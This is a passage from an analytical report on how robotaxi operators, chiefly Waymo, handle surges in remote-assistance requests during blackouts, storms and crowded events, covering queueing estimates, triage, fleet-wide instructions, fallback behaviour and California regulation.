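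A blackout could combine these two conditions. Responders would have a long queue of similar questions, and nearly all of the crossings would be safe to approve. The few unsafe ones would be easy to overlook in a hurry. But a responder who has just checked thirty dark junctions may judge the next one faster than somebody who sees one a month. Only an experiment with trained responders and realistic requests could show which effect is larger.

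A surge would produce more wrong answers even if accuracy didn't change. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is wrong. In the example, responders give 67 answers a minute on a normal evening, or about four wrong ones an hour. During the outage they give 140 a minute, or about eight wrong ones an hour. If haste also raised the error rate by the same proportion as it did among the radiologists, there would be about 22. The starting error rate is invented, but the proportional increase would be the same with a different one.

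Some wrong answers would also lengthen the queue. If a responder tells a car to wait when it could have gone, the car stays in the road and must ask again. Wrongly telling a car to go gets it moving, so the mistake looks like a success in the queue's statistics. An operator that judged its responders mainly by how quickly they cleared requests would therefore notice the first mistake much sooner than the second, which is usually more dangerous.

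### The school bus in Austin

The clearest documented mistake by a Waymo responder happened on an ordinary morning in Austin, Texas, at about 7:55 AM on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop in this situation.

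An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped correctly, before any other vehicle did. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. A responder in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and nobody crashed.

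No surge is known to have caused this mistake. The NTSB doesn't mention a backlog, a staff shortage or a heavy workload. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. The investigators have not determined the probable cause, and may yet find that the responder was busy or hurried. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman expects their final report to take 12 to 24 months.

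The responder also can't be blamed for the whole pattern in Austin. The city's school district has reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year. Waymo had already told the federal road safety regulator in December 2025 that it would recall 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The public findings don't establish how many of the other cases involved a responder.

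The Austin mistake still matters for surges because the Waymo car had been doing the right thing until it got its answer. Its software was unsure whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting a confident reply from a person. Cars ask for help mostly about things they can't judge well themselves, which limits their ability to catch wrong answers. The mistake in Austin affected one car, but an operator who sent the same wrong answer to every car with a similar question could affect hundreds.

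## Reducing, grouping and prioritising the questions

An operator can shrink a backlog by making its cars ask less often, answering many of them at once, choosing which to help first, or adding people. Waymo says it has done several of these since December 2025, but it has published very little about how well they work.

### Waymo's alert and blackout mark

In its January filing, Waymo said it had already begun using an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. It also described a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer requests.

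A surge should be easy to detect. Suppose responders normally get two dark-signal requests a minute and an alert goes off when they get ten in a minute. Chance alone would trigger it about once a fortnight, which staff could tolerate. In the queueing example, the 800 cars caught in the outage initially send 200 requests a minute, so the alert would go off within seconds.

Acting on the alert is harder, since the alert doesn't shorten the queue by itself. In the example, more than 350 cars would be waiting five minutes after the lights went out. An earlier warning would probably have helped on 20 December, but Waymo knew about the outage for hours before it suspended its service, so a lack of information doesn't explain the whole delay.

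The alert Waymo described also covers only one kind of question. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. Crowds and traffic caused the jam, so an alert that counts dark traffic signals would presumably have missed it. KQED does not report whether the cars were waiting for responders.

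Marking a region does more, because it changes how the cars interpret what their cameras record. Suppose a car's camera evidence is 100 times as likely if a signal is dark as it is if the signal is lit but hard to see. If only one signal in 1,000 is dark on an ordinary evening, the probability that this one is dark is about 9%, so a request for help is reasonable. In a region marked as having lost power to nine signals in ten, the same evidence makes the probability 99.9%. Waymo has not described its method, and these numbers are invented, but they show how a single fact about the region could remove hundreds of questions.

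The mark could also cause mistakes. Suppose power returns to one junction but the region stays marked. Glare makes the signal hard to read, and the camera evidence favours "lit" by only 5 to 1. A car without the mark would treat the signal as working, but a car with it would still think the signal was more likely dark. Every car with the mark that met the same glare would tend to make the same mistake.

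In its filing, Waymo says the mark reduces requests about dark signals. According to Wang, Waymo's Chinmay Jain went further at the March hearing, saying that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo has not published how many requests remain.

The timing of the mark also matters. If Waymo marked the region at the height of the example's surge, the backlog would still take about eight minutes to clear, as it would if the power came back, unless the mark also resolved the questions cars had already sent.

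### One answer for many cars

The blackout mark works much like a fleet-wide instruction, where one human decision goes to every affected system instead of a separate answer to each. Waymo hasn't said whether a person or a computer applies the mark. Jain told the hearing that Waymo could now "communicate to the fleet" during a regional outage.

A more limited option is to group identical questions. Software could collect all requests about the signal at one junction and show them to one responder, whose answer would go to all the cars there and to any that arrived in the next ten minutes.

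If the 200 requests a minute in the example concerned 100 junctions, and each answer stayed valid for ten minutes, responders would have to give only ten answers a minute for those junctions. The 50 requests a minute from other cities would bring the total to 60, well within the 140 they can handle.

The saving depends on the type of question. "Is this signal dark?" has the same answer for every car at the junction until the power comes back, but the answer to "Is it safe for me to go now?" depends on a particular cyclist or van and may be out of date in seconds. Waymo's confirmation request asks a responder to verify that going is "safe and appropriate", which seems to combine the two. If half the requests in the example were of the second kind, responders would face about 160 requests a minute, and a queue would still form, though more slowly.

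Grouping can also fail by putting unlike cases together. A traffic signal may work for one street and be dark for another. Waymo noted in its blog post that police had to direct traffic at some junctions on 20 December. A car that treated one of those junctions as an ordinary four-way stop could have driven against an officer's signals.

San Francisco's emergency managers and fire department already issue "avoid the area" notices, and they asked Waymo to feed these directly into its software. Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response, could not commit to that at the hearing, KQED reported. A direct link would remove the delay while a person at Waymo reads and acts on each notice. But a notice that covered too much of the city would push hundreds of cars onto the remaining streets.

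### When every car repeats the same mistake

A shared answer removes the backlog by making every car depend on one judgement, which is the main objection to it. On 20 December, Waymo's cars crossed about 7,000 dark signals. If responders had approved each crossing separately, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error each time, they would have made about seven mistakes. If one equally reliable person had approved all 7,000 with a single instruction, the expected number of mistakes would also be seven, but there would be a 999 in 1,000 chance of no mistakes and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 7,000.

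Whether that is a worse gamble depends on how quickly the operator notices the mistakes. Seven unrelated mistakes may go unnoticed, but a run of identical ones would show up quickly, and the operator could withdraw the instruction after a few dozen. The operator can also check one instruction far more carefully than a routine confirmation. Five people studying it for ten minutes each would use less than an hour of staff time, while 7,000 confirmations at 30 seconds each would take 58 hours.

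But a fleet-wide instruction is harder to get right, because nobody can look at every junction in a third of a city the way a responder can look at one junction before approving a crossing. An instruction that is correct for most junctions will almost certainly be wrong for a few, such as those where power has returned or a police officer is directing traffic.

The instruction also removes some of the evidence that would reveal the error. Each question from a car gives the operator a picture of a junction. If the cars stop sending questions, the operator has to learn about problems from crashes, complaints or the police.

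The companies usually reply that the software would reject dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office (2026) says that the federal investigation into the school bus mistake in Austin casts doubt on this claim. The software can still protect a child it sees in the road by braking, but the Austin car did not detect that the answer to its question was wrong.

Waymo's trouble with floods shows that a fleet-wide correction can fall short. In May 2026, it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo updated their software, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, cars in San Francisco stopped at flooded streets and blocked junctions.

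Engadget doesn't report that the update made the San Francisco cars stop, or that they were waiting for answers. But correcting every car in a fleet in the same way can replace one shared mistake with the opposite one. Telling cars to be more cautious can also be unsafe. If the account of the engineers' command in Wuhan is right, a single order to stop left around a hundred cars standing on main roads.

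### Limiting a shared answer

An operator could try the instruction on a few cars before sending it to all of them. If n crossings pass without a mistake, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Suppose the operator tries the instruction on 100 of the 800 cars, and each crosses a dark junction every four minutes, which gives 25 crossings a minute:

| Error rate to rule out | Crossings needed without a mistake | Time with 100 cars |
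|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | About 1 minute |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 hours |

A short trial would therefore catch a badly wrong instruction, but not a rare error. Most of the backlog in the example builds up within ten minutes, so the operator can't wait two hours for a longer test and would have to run it beforehand, in simulation and during smaller outages. The trial also has to include different kinds of junction, since 3,000 crossings of the same quiet corner show very little about how the instruction would work at a tram crossing.

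Limiting where and how long the mark applies reduces the number of cars that a mistake can affect. The mark could cover only the streets without power and expire after half an hour unless somebody renews it. On 20 December, the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, so an operator shouldn't set the expiry by those estimates alone. If the mark expired for every car at 8 PM while the lights were still out, the cars would all start asking again at once, causing another surge. The operator could avoid this by letting the mark expire one district at a time.

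The operator could also keep checking a sample of crossings. If cars in the example sent one crossing in 20 to a responder, without waiting for the answer, that would make ten requests a minute, or about 7% of the responders' capacity. An instruction that was wrong everywhere would show up in seconds. If it were wrong at one crossing in 50, the first sampled mistake would appear after about five minutes on average, when the cars would already have made around 20 wrong crossings. Sampling therefore only limits the damage, and only if the responders recognise the mistakes they see.

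On balance, a narrow factual instruction seems better than leaving hundreds of cars in the road. Telling the cars "The signals in this area have no power" lets each one judge the traffic in front of it, while "Proceed through dark junctions" would take away more of that judgement for little extra benefit. Waymo describes the mark as added context, which suggests that it chose the narrower kind of instruction, but it has not published the limits it puts on the mark or any test results.

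### Helping the most harmful stops first

When responders can't answer everybody quickly, they can triage requests by ranking them according to the harm that waiting would cause, so that a car blocking a fire engine gets help before one standing at an empty corner. SFCTA reports that Waymo told the hearing it was creating a triage-type system for prioritising operational issues. It isn't clear whether this ranks requests from cars, calls from the emergency services, or both.

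Triage adds little delay for other requests if few requests are urgent. In the example, one of the 70 responders becomes free roughly every 0.4 seconds, even at the height of the outage. If 5% of requests went to the front of the queue, they would wait almost no time, and the other 95% would take about 4.7 minutes instead of 4.5. If most requests counted as urgent, they would have to queue behind one another.

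The cμ rule, a standard method in scheduling theory, ranks tasks by the harm each minute of delay causes, divided by the time the task needs. Suppose a car delaying an ambulance causes 100 points of harm a minute and needs ten minutes of a responder's time, so it scores 10. A car at an ordinary junction causes 8 points a minute but needs only half a minute, so it scores 16 and goes first. That is reasonable for one such car, but in a surge, hundreds of quick cases could keep the ambulance waiting indefinitely. The rule also assumes that harm grows steadily with time, which isn't true for a patient in cardiac arrest. An operator would do better to put emergencies in a separate class that always goes first and use the rule for the rest.

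The ranking should also account for which cars block others. Sam Gebler, president of the local firefighters' union, told KQED that Waymo cars sometimes travel in a long line, and that the rest "turn into paperweights" if the first one doesn't know what to do. The software has to detect that the cars are in a line to rank the first one highest.

Triage fails most easily when nobody knows which stopped car is causing harm. A car's sensors may not show that the vehicle behind it is heading to a fire. On 20 December, Waymo got some of this information from the mayor. Mass Transit reports that for three hours after his first text, about a blocked fire truck, he kept texting Waymo's co-chief executive about cars in other places. His texts bypassed the hotline queue, but they covered only the cases he happened to hear about.

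### People kept free for emergencies

An operator can also reserve some staff for urgent cases. Waymo has an Event Response Team for crashes and safety incidents, and only that team could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

If five of the 70 responders in the example were reserved for emergencies, the response time for the other cars in the blacked-out city would rise from 4.5 minutes to about 5.4. Somebody becomes free every 0.4 seconds anyway, so putting urgent requests first would protect them almost as well without leaving any responders idle. A reserve makes much more sense when each job is long or needs special training. A dispatcher may need to talk to someone for ten minutes, and if everyone who can take the call is on a similar one, the wait could be very long.

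Waymo's hotline seems to have had this problem in December, when dispatchers spent long periods on hold. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, Cooper told the hearing that Waymo had since made sure a line of communication was "always open for large-scale events". Waymo also increased training for the people who answer the hotline. An open line helps only if the person who answers can get a car moved, and Cooper's description doesn't establish that.

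The day before the hearing, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer got in and drove the car out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). There was no known surge in requests for help, and a specialist team was already in place. Patrick Rabbitt, the San Francisco Fire Department's deputy chief of operations, told the supervisors that firefighters can't always reach Waymo by phone, and that even when they can, the remote operators sometimes can't move the vehicle.

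### Spacing out repeated requests

Software engineers often make programs wait before repeating a failed request. A program might wait up to one second after the first failure, then up to two, four and eight seconds after later ones, with the exact wait chosen at random each time. Doubling the maximum wait reduces the load on an overloaded service, and the randomness stops thousands of programs from retrying at the same time.

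Robotaxis with blocking requests apparently don't send them twice, so spacing out retries would have done little for the backlog in San Francisco. Spacing would be more useful after a lost connection. If 60 cars reconnected together, as could have happened in Cruise's outage in June 2022, each could wait a random time of up to five minutes before asking for help. Responders would then get about 12 requests a minute instead of 60 at once.

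The total work stays the same, and some cars stand still longer than necessary. An operator would have to exempt urgent cases, or a car in front of a fire station might wait its full five minutes while responders sat idle. A better version for the hotline would be to call dispatchers back in the order they rang. They could then hang up without losing their place, and wouldn't add to the queue by ringing again.

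### Calling in more people

Surge staffing means having extra responders who can start work when requests exceed normal levels. When the supervisors pressed Waymo on this in March, the company gave general answers. Jain said that Waymo analyses demand in detail and has "dynamic systems" for increasing the supply of remote assistance. He also said that the responders' location "had no implications" for the December outage. Cooper added that Waymo had improved its staffing for significant incidents.

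Neither of them gave the supervisors much they could check. Cooper said he couldn't provide the number of extra staff Waymo had hired for surges. According to SFCTA, the company also declined to give its ratio of remote operators to vehicles or say when its capacity would increase. Declining to give the ratio is odd, because Waymo (2026) had published the numbers of remote operators and vehicles two weeks earlier. Perhaps the supervisors wanted a ratio for San Francisco or for emergencies, which those numbers don't provide.

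Supervisor Bilal Mahmood concluded that Waymo needed to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies", The Voice of San Francisco reported. His colleague Myrna Melgar told KQED that the company's support was adequate for day-to-day work but not for a disaster. They had no numbers that might have reassured them.

Waymo's January filing describes a team of incident managers on duty around the clock, with over 100 years of combined experience in public safety, and more than 100 specialists available at any hour for the most serious incidents. These people could make Waymo significantly quicker to notice a problem and decide what to do. But the filing doesn't say that they answer cars' requests, so they can't be counted with the 70 responders.

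Extra responders are useful only if they start quickly. If 70 more people joined the original 70 half an hour into the example outage, they would clear the backlog in about nine minutes. But before they started, the average car in the affected city would have spent about 13 minutes waiting for answers. People responding from home would need a secure connection, a working screen and current certification for the right type of request. An operator could get help faster by reassigning staff already at work in other jobs, provided the same emergency isn't keeping them busy.

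Retrieval crews need a reserve as well. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company knew of 62 manual retrievals during the blackout, all by its own roadside staff or tow trucks. Emergency crews moved two more cars. The hearing also covered partnerships with companies such as DoorDash, whose gig workers can help with stalled cars. Blasting News describes their job as closing doors that passengers have left open, which would do little for a car stopped at a junction where the traffic lights are out.

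### Research on sharing out human help

Computer scientists have studied how a model should choose which cases to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the name "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). In its basic form, the rule compares the expected costs of mistakes:

Ask a person if: model's expected cost − person's expected cost > cost of asking

The rule accounts for the person's ability, so a model shouldn't pass on a case that the person would probably get wrong too. A limit on workload works like a higher penalty for asking. In the example, after dealing with the other cities, responders can handle about 90 of the 200 requests a minute from the affected city. The penalty would rise until only the 90 most valuable questions got through. The cars that sent the other 110 would have to manage without help, which is acceptable only if they can do something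 safe on their own.

A limit on the average workload doesn't prevent surges. A system allowed to pass 10% of its cases to humans over a month could stay within that limit and still pass on every case during a five-hour blackout, since five hours is less than 1% of the month.

Later work limited how many cases each person could receive. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) divided possible fraud cases among teams of nine simulated analysts, each with a maximum workload. Its method reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4% on average compared with the alternatives. *Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) lets developers control, during training, how work is divided between the model and each expert.

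*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) instead chooses an expert based on which answers remain plausible under the model. On two sets of human-labelled images, it cut the experts' workload by up to a factor of 11. Waymo's responders would have needed a much smaller reduction in the example, but labelling images doesn't involve traffic or a queue.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) presents an algorithm that decides which online posts to send to human reviewers. It weighs the harm of leaving a post unreviewed against the delay that another review would add, so as the queue grows, it sends only posts that risk more harm. In experiments with datasets of online comments, it made substantially fewer wrong decisions than the fixed thresholds that platforms commonly use. A rising threshold seems useful for surges in robotaxi requests too,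 since a car with a fixed threshold asks the same question however many cars are already waiting. However, a waiting car can block a street, which an unreviewed post can't, and raising the threshold would make cars less careful when the city was in the most trouble.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces an algorithm of the same name that helps a few people supervise many robots while teaching them. The algorithm repeatedly scores each robot's priority and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest scores. Those people take control for a while, and the robots' shared software learns from what they do. The paper's own scoring method considers whether a robot has broken a constraint and needs a reset, how uncertain its software is, and how likely it is to fail.

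The researchers compared this method with four others on 100 simulated robots and ran a test with four real robot arms and two remote supervisors. They measured how much the fleet achieved for the human effort it used. Their method scored up to 8.8 times higher than the alternatives, which suggests that the choice of which robot to help can matter a great deal.

None of these studies reports a test in which one outside event makes most of a fleet ask for help at once. Fleet-DAgger's model treats what happens to one robot as independent of what happens to the others, although the robots share software. Lykouris and Weng come closer by letting the rate at which posts arrive change over time, but the posts in their model don't delay each other.

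Ranking requests by need works best when the needs differ. In a blackout, hundreds of cars might report nearly the same uncertainty about nearly the same junctions, so their scores would be almost equal. To choose between them, an operator would need information the scores leave out, such as which car is at the front of a line and which is blocking an ambulance.

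## What systems do when no answer comes

However well an operator ranks its queue, a large surge will leave some cars waiting minutes for an answer. What a car does in the meantime is its fallback behaviour. A fallback that makes sense for one car can cause much more trouble when hundreds use it together:

| Fallback | Harm when one car does it | Harm when hundreds do |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in place | Drivers behind have to go round it | Parallel streets block too, so buses and fire engines run out of detours |
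| Pull over | It takes up some kerb space | The kerb fills on the busiest streets, and the remaining cars stop in traffic |
| Proceed carefully after a time limit | A small chance of a crash | The same mistake at many junctions |
| Return to base | One taxi fewer, and a little extra traffic | Queues on the roads to the depots |
| Withdraw beforehand | One taxi fewer | The city loses a transport service, possibly when people most need it |

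### The minimal risk condition

SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. This is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the standard allows it to be at the roadside, at a depot or even in the car's own lane. Companies generally describe their robotaxis as level 4, which means the software can reach this condition by itself, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over.

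Smith has argued for four years that the definition needs a minimum standard for a stop. He would class a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while waiting for remote assistance. If it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better label. The level 3 label seems reasonable for a car that can't leave a dark junction until a responder approves, because it depends on the responder much as a level 3 car depends on its driver.

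A floor would help, but it would still apply to one car at a time. The definition is about the risk of a crash, and a stationary car with its hazard lights on may be unlikely to crash while it holds up everybody else. How much the delay matters depends on how many other cars have stopped.

Suppose a district has 1,000 junctions and a fire engine has to pass through 20 of them. If one robotaxi has stopped at a random junction, the chance that it is on the fire engine's route is 2%, and the driver can probably go round the block. If 100 robotaxis have stopped in the same way at different junctions, the chance of meeting at least one is about 88%, and the next street may be blocked as well.

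Real stops are less evenly spread. During the December blackout, six Waymo cars blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven more closed a road at Alamo Square, according to a Fast Company investigation summarised by GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site. Clusters like these block fewer places than the same number of scattered cars would, but each place is harder to clear.

### Waiting or pulling over

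Waiting in place is a good fallback if an answer comes within seconds, and it is simple because the car doesn't have to judge anything else about the street. Longer delays do more harm, and they can harm passengers as well as traffic. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger who sat in a stationary Waymo for about ten minutes in May while two vandals smashed the windscreen. He could not get customer service to move the car.

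Pulling over is usually better for everyone than stopping in place. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reported that some cars pulled over on 20 December while others stopped where they were. But a car waiting at a dark junction often has no legal place to stop within reach. It may have to cross the junction to find one, and it is still waiting for permission to cross.

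Kerb space is probably a smaller problem, at least across a whole city. In the earlier queueing example, the blacked-out city had about 420 cars waiting. If each side of a typical block has 15 spaces and one in ten is free, those cars would fill the free spaces on about 280 block sides. A large district has that many, but the cars would bunch on the main roads, where spaces are scarcest. Some would have to stop in bus stops or cycle lanes, or drive around looking for somewhere better.

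### Proceeding after a time limit

A car could instead wait for a set time and then cross by itself, treating the dark signal as a four-way stop. Cars would rarely reach the limit on a normal evening, when answers arrive within seconds, but in a surge it would keep the backlog from holding them in the road indefinitely.

In the queueing example, suppose that each car in the blacked-out city crosses if no responder has picked up its question within a minute. About 200 of the 800 cars would be standing still at any moment, instead of 420. But around 60 crossings a minute, or four in ten, would go ahead without an answer. If one in 1,000 of those went wrong, the fleet would make three or four mistakes an hour. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the mistakes are, since a clumsy crossing at walking pace is much less serious than a collision with a cyclist.

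A time limit suits some questions better than others. A car that is unsure whether a signal is dark can still inch forward and watch the traffic, but one that is unsure how deep the water is should stay where it is. The cars in Waymo's flood recall, however, had software that might not stop for flooded lanes, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*.

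Fallbacks help only when a car recognises that something is wrong. In The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, a reprint of a New York Times article, Philip Koopman says that robotaxis often don't recognise this, and so never ask for help. The article describes a Waymo car that had stopped at a junction on 4 July when a man put a firework on the road and lit it. The car, with two passengers inside, drove over the firework as it exploded. A rule about unanswered questions would not have prevented this if the car did not detect a problem. According to GSMinfo, police officers in Austin knock on the windows of empty cars that are stuck to make them call for support.

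### Returning to base

Sending a car back to its depot removes it from the street, so it is the tidiest fallback for a single car. With hundreds of cars, another queue forms at the depot. If an operator's depots can take in ten cars a minute, 800 cars need 80 minutes to get inside. If they all set off at once, most will have to queue on nearby roads.

Waymo avoided this on 20 December, at least in principle, by telling its cars to park first and then bringing them back in waves. The method depends on the cars having somewhere to park, streets clear enough to drive on, and enough charge left for the trip home. Some cars did not have enough charge on 4 July.

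### Flat batteries on 4 July

More than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront on 4 July 2026 to watch fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. The Star reports that Waymo sent an employee to the city's Emergency Operations Center, agreed to limit where riders could hail its cars, and had a team that could take manual control of stuck vehicles. Reports of stalled Waymo cars still began to reach the centre more than two hours before the show started at 9:30 PM.

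Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco on July 4, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). One witness counted about 20. The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. Some cars drove off once the traffic cleared, but others ran out of battery while idling.

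A stop is a stable condition only while the battery lasts. Until the battery runs out, a responder may be able to get the car moving with a short answer. After that, the car needs a tow truck, and on 4 July the tow trucks couldn't get through the traffic. The city's emergency management department wrote that the stalled cars were not cleared for two hours. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that some removals took three to four hours. An operator could reduce this risk by recalling cars with little charge before a big event, while the roads are still open.

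None of these accounts reports a surge of requests for help. They describe cars that stopped in a crowd. Some drove off once the traffic cleared, which suggests they were blocked by traffic rather than waiting for an answer. Koopman repeated to ABC7 San Francisco his general point that Waymo has too few responders for a mass stop, but he did not say this had happened on 4 July.

A surge could still have gone unreported. Many people nearby lost mobile phone service that evening. If the cars lost service too, they could not have asked for help. Waymo has not published the number of requests or said whether its cars stayed connected.

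It is also unclear how much of the jam Waymo caused. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote that its cars had become "immobilized in travel lanes" by the end of the show and brought traffic to a standstill. Waymo says only that they "contributed to congestion". In a letter to the city, Uber pointed to several obstructions by Waymo cars, but Uber competes with Waymo for passengers. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, notes that more people than expected came to see the fireworks, many in their own cars. Those drivers would have had a slow trip home anyway.

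### Flooded streets on 18 November

On Wednesday 18 November, downtown San Francisco had more rain than on any other 18 November since 1918. According to Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, Waymo had been watching the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road. It paused service across the Bay Area shortly after 11 AM. By then, some cars had stopped on flooded streets. Lurie counted at least five.

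Amy Gutiérrez was a passenger in a Waymo car that stopped at the flooded junction of Fell Street and Masonic Avenue while other drivers honked. Waymo's staff tried for half an hour to move it before getting it into the right-hand lane. Infobae reports that they manoeuvred it remotely but doesn't say whether they suggested a path or used Waymo's tool for prompting a stopped car to creep forward.

In half an hour, a responder can answer 60 routine confirmations at 30 seconds each. Five cars that each need half an hour occupy only five responders, so they wouldn't cause a general backlog. But if 200 cars had each needed that long, 70 responders would have taken almost an hour and a half to free them all. Cutting the fleet before the storm may therefore have mattered more than anything the responders could do once cars were stuck.

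The news reports describe stalled cars but don't mention a surge of requests. Engadget mentions another car that idled in the middle of a road and told its rider to stay inside, but doesn't say whether the car was waiting for an answer.

The five stranded cars Lurie reported aren't comparable with the 1,593 stops on 20 December, so the two figures don't show that Waymo has improved enormously. Lurie gave a minimum number of cars that people had noticed, while the December figure counts stoppage events from Waymo's own records. Waymo has not released a similar count for 18 November.

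### Leaving before the storm

Waymo briefly resumed service the next day. On Sunday 22 November, after several days of talks with the city about the forecast, it announced another pause, starting at 4 AM on Monday, with no end date. Waymo cited forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and the city's advice to avoid nonessential travel, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). It also wanted to keep roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*.

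Unlike the other disruptions, this one had no reports of stranded cars or a surge in requests, as one would expect with the service off the road. It was the clearest example of withdrawing service as a fallback, but not the first. Waymo also paused in San Francisco on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In May 2026, it suspended service in Atlanta and Texas as storms approached over a holiday weekend, according to Associated Press' *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas*, though one of its cars had already been stranded.

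Withdrawal works only if somebody predicts the event. Forecasters can warn of a storm days ahead, and fireworks shows are scheduled. Nobody forecast the substation fire on 20 December, and an earthquake would come with even less notice. In events like these, the cars will already be on the street, so the operator still needs one of the other fallbacks.

### The December fixes

After the blackout, Waymo promised to give its cars more information about power cuts and to improve its emergency procedures. The disruptions of 2026 provide almost no evidence about the first promise. Marking a region as blacked out would not have helped the cars deal with crowds or rising water. When a smaller power cut hit San Francisco in July, Waymo paused its service. Pausing avoids a surge in requests for help, but doesn't show whether the cars could have handled the outage. A real test would be a large power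 cut in which the fleet kept running and Waymo published the number of help requests and the response times.

There is more evidence about emergency procedures, and it is mixed. On 4 July, Waymo had a representative in the city's operations centre and a recovery team, but its cars still blocked roads for hours. In November, it acted earlier, reducing the fleet before the first storm and stopping the service before the second. This looks like progress in deciding when to stop, one of the main points on which its conduct on 20 December was criticised. It does not show that the cars themselves cope better with unusual conditions, and frequent pauses could suggest that Waymo doubts they do.

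### What riders lose

Pausing service can prevent a jam, but riders then have to travel some other way or give up their trips. Waymo provides about 500,000 paid trips a week with nearly 4,000 cars, according to The Star, which works out to about 18 trips per car per day. It had around 1,000 cars in San Francisco in December 2025. If that number hasn't changed much, each day without service there affects roughly 18,000 trips. The true figure for a stormy day is probably lower, since fewer people go out.

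The pause on 23 November came at a bad time for riders. ABC News quotes Lurie as telling residents to use Monday for errands and holiday travel, but Waymo stopped at 4 AM that day. By then the forecast was milder than his first warning, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper that cited the San Francisco Chronicle. The heaviest rain was due on Tuesday night, and officials expected the worst tidal flooding on Tuesday and Wednesday.

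Waymo could perhaps have run on Monday and stopped that night. Forecasters did expect some tidal flooding from Monday onwards, however, and several of its cars had been stuck in water only five days earlier. The decision comes down to a comparison:

Withdraw if: chance of serious disruption × harm it would cause > cost of the lost service

For example, if a serious jam would do as much harm as losing 180,000 trips, giving up 18,000 trips is worthwhile whenever the chance of a jam is above 10%. A milder forecast lowers that chance, so an operator should be willing to change its decision as the forecast changes.

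Withdrawing part of the fleet might achieve most of the benefit. In the queueing example, responders could just about keep up with 400 cars in the blacked-out city but not with 800, so taking half the cars off the road would remove nearly all the delay and keep half the service. Jeffrey Tumlin, former head of San Francisco's transport agency, has suggested that regulators ask how many automated vehicles are reasonable for a given time, place and weather (quoted in Small, 2025, *Waymo Shut Down San Francisco Robotaxis on Christmas*). For storms and big events, this seems a better question than whether the service should run at all, though the right number would depend on how often the cars ask for help in those conditions.

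Withdrawing robotaxis from service will cause more disruption if people come to rely on them. In a storm, human taxi drivers decide separately whether to keep working, so some go home and others stay on the road. A robotaxi company can remove every car in a region with one decision. Its passengers then all need another ride at the same time, when buses and trains may also have cut their services, as they did on 20 December.

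In November, the city wanted people to stay home, so a pause fitted its advice. In an evacuation, officials would want people to leave, and a company that withdrew its fleet for safety would strand residents without cars. Keeping the fleet running could be just as bad if the cars stopped on the escape routes.

Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover this mass dependence on automated vehicles, along with lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. Smith also cites a late 2024 recommendation from a federal advisory committee, since disbanded, that planners study how a loss of skills or labour could affect evacuations. That loss could be serious if robotaxis replace most taxi drivers, because a city could not quickly find and license new drivers when the robotaxis stopped running.

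## What regulators require of operators

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits robotaxis need to drive on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. The state tightened its rules considerably in 2026, but the new rules on remote assistance set no minimum number of responders and no time limit for responding to a car's request for help.

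| Requirement | Date | Does it cover a surge? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer emergency officials within 30 seconds | In force from 1 July 2026 | Yes for officials' calls, no for requests from cars |
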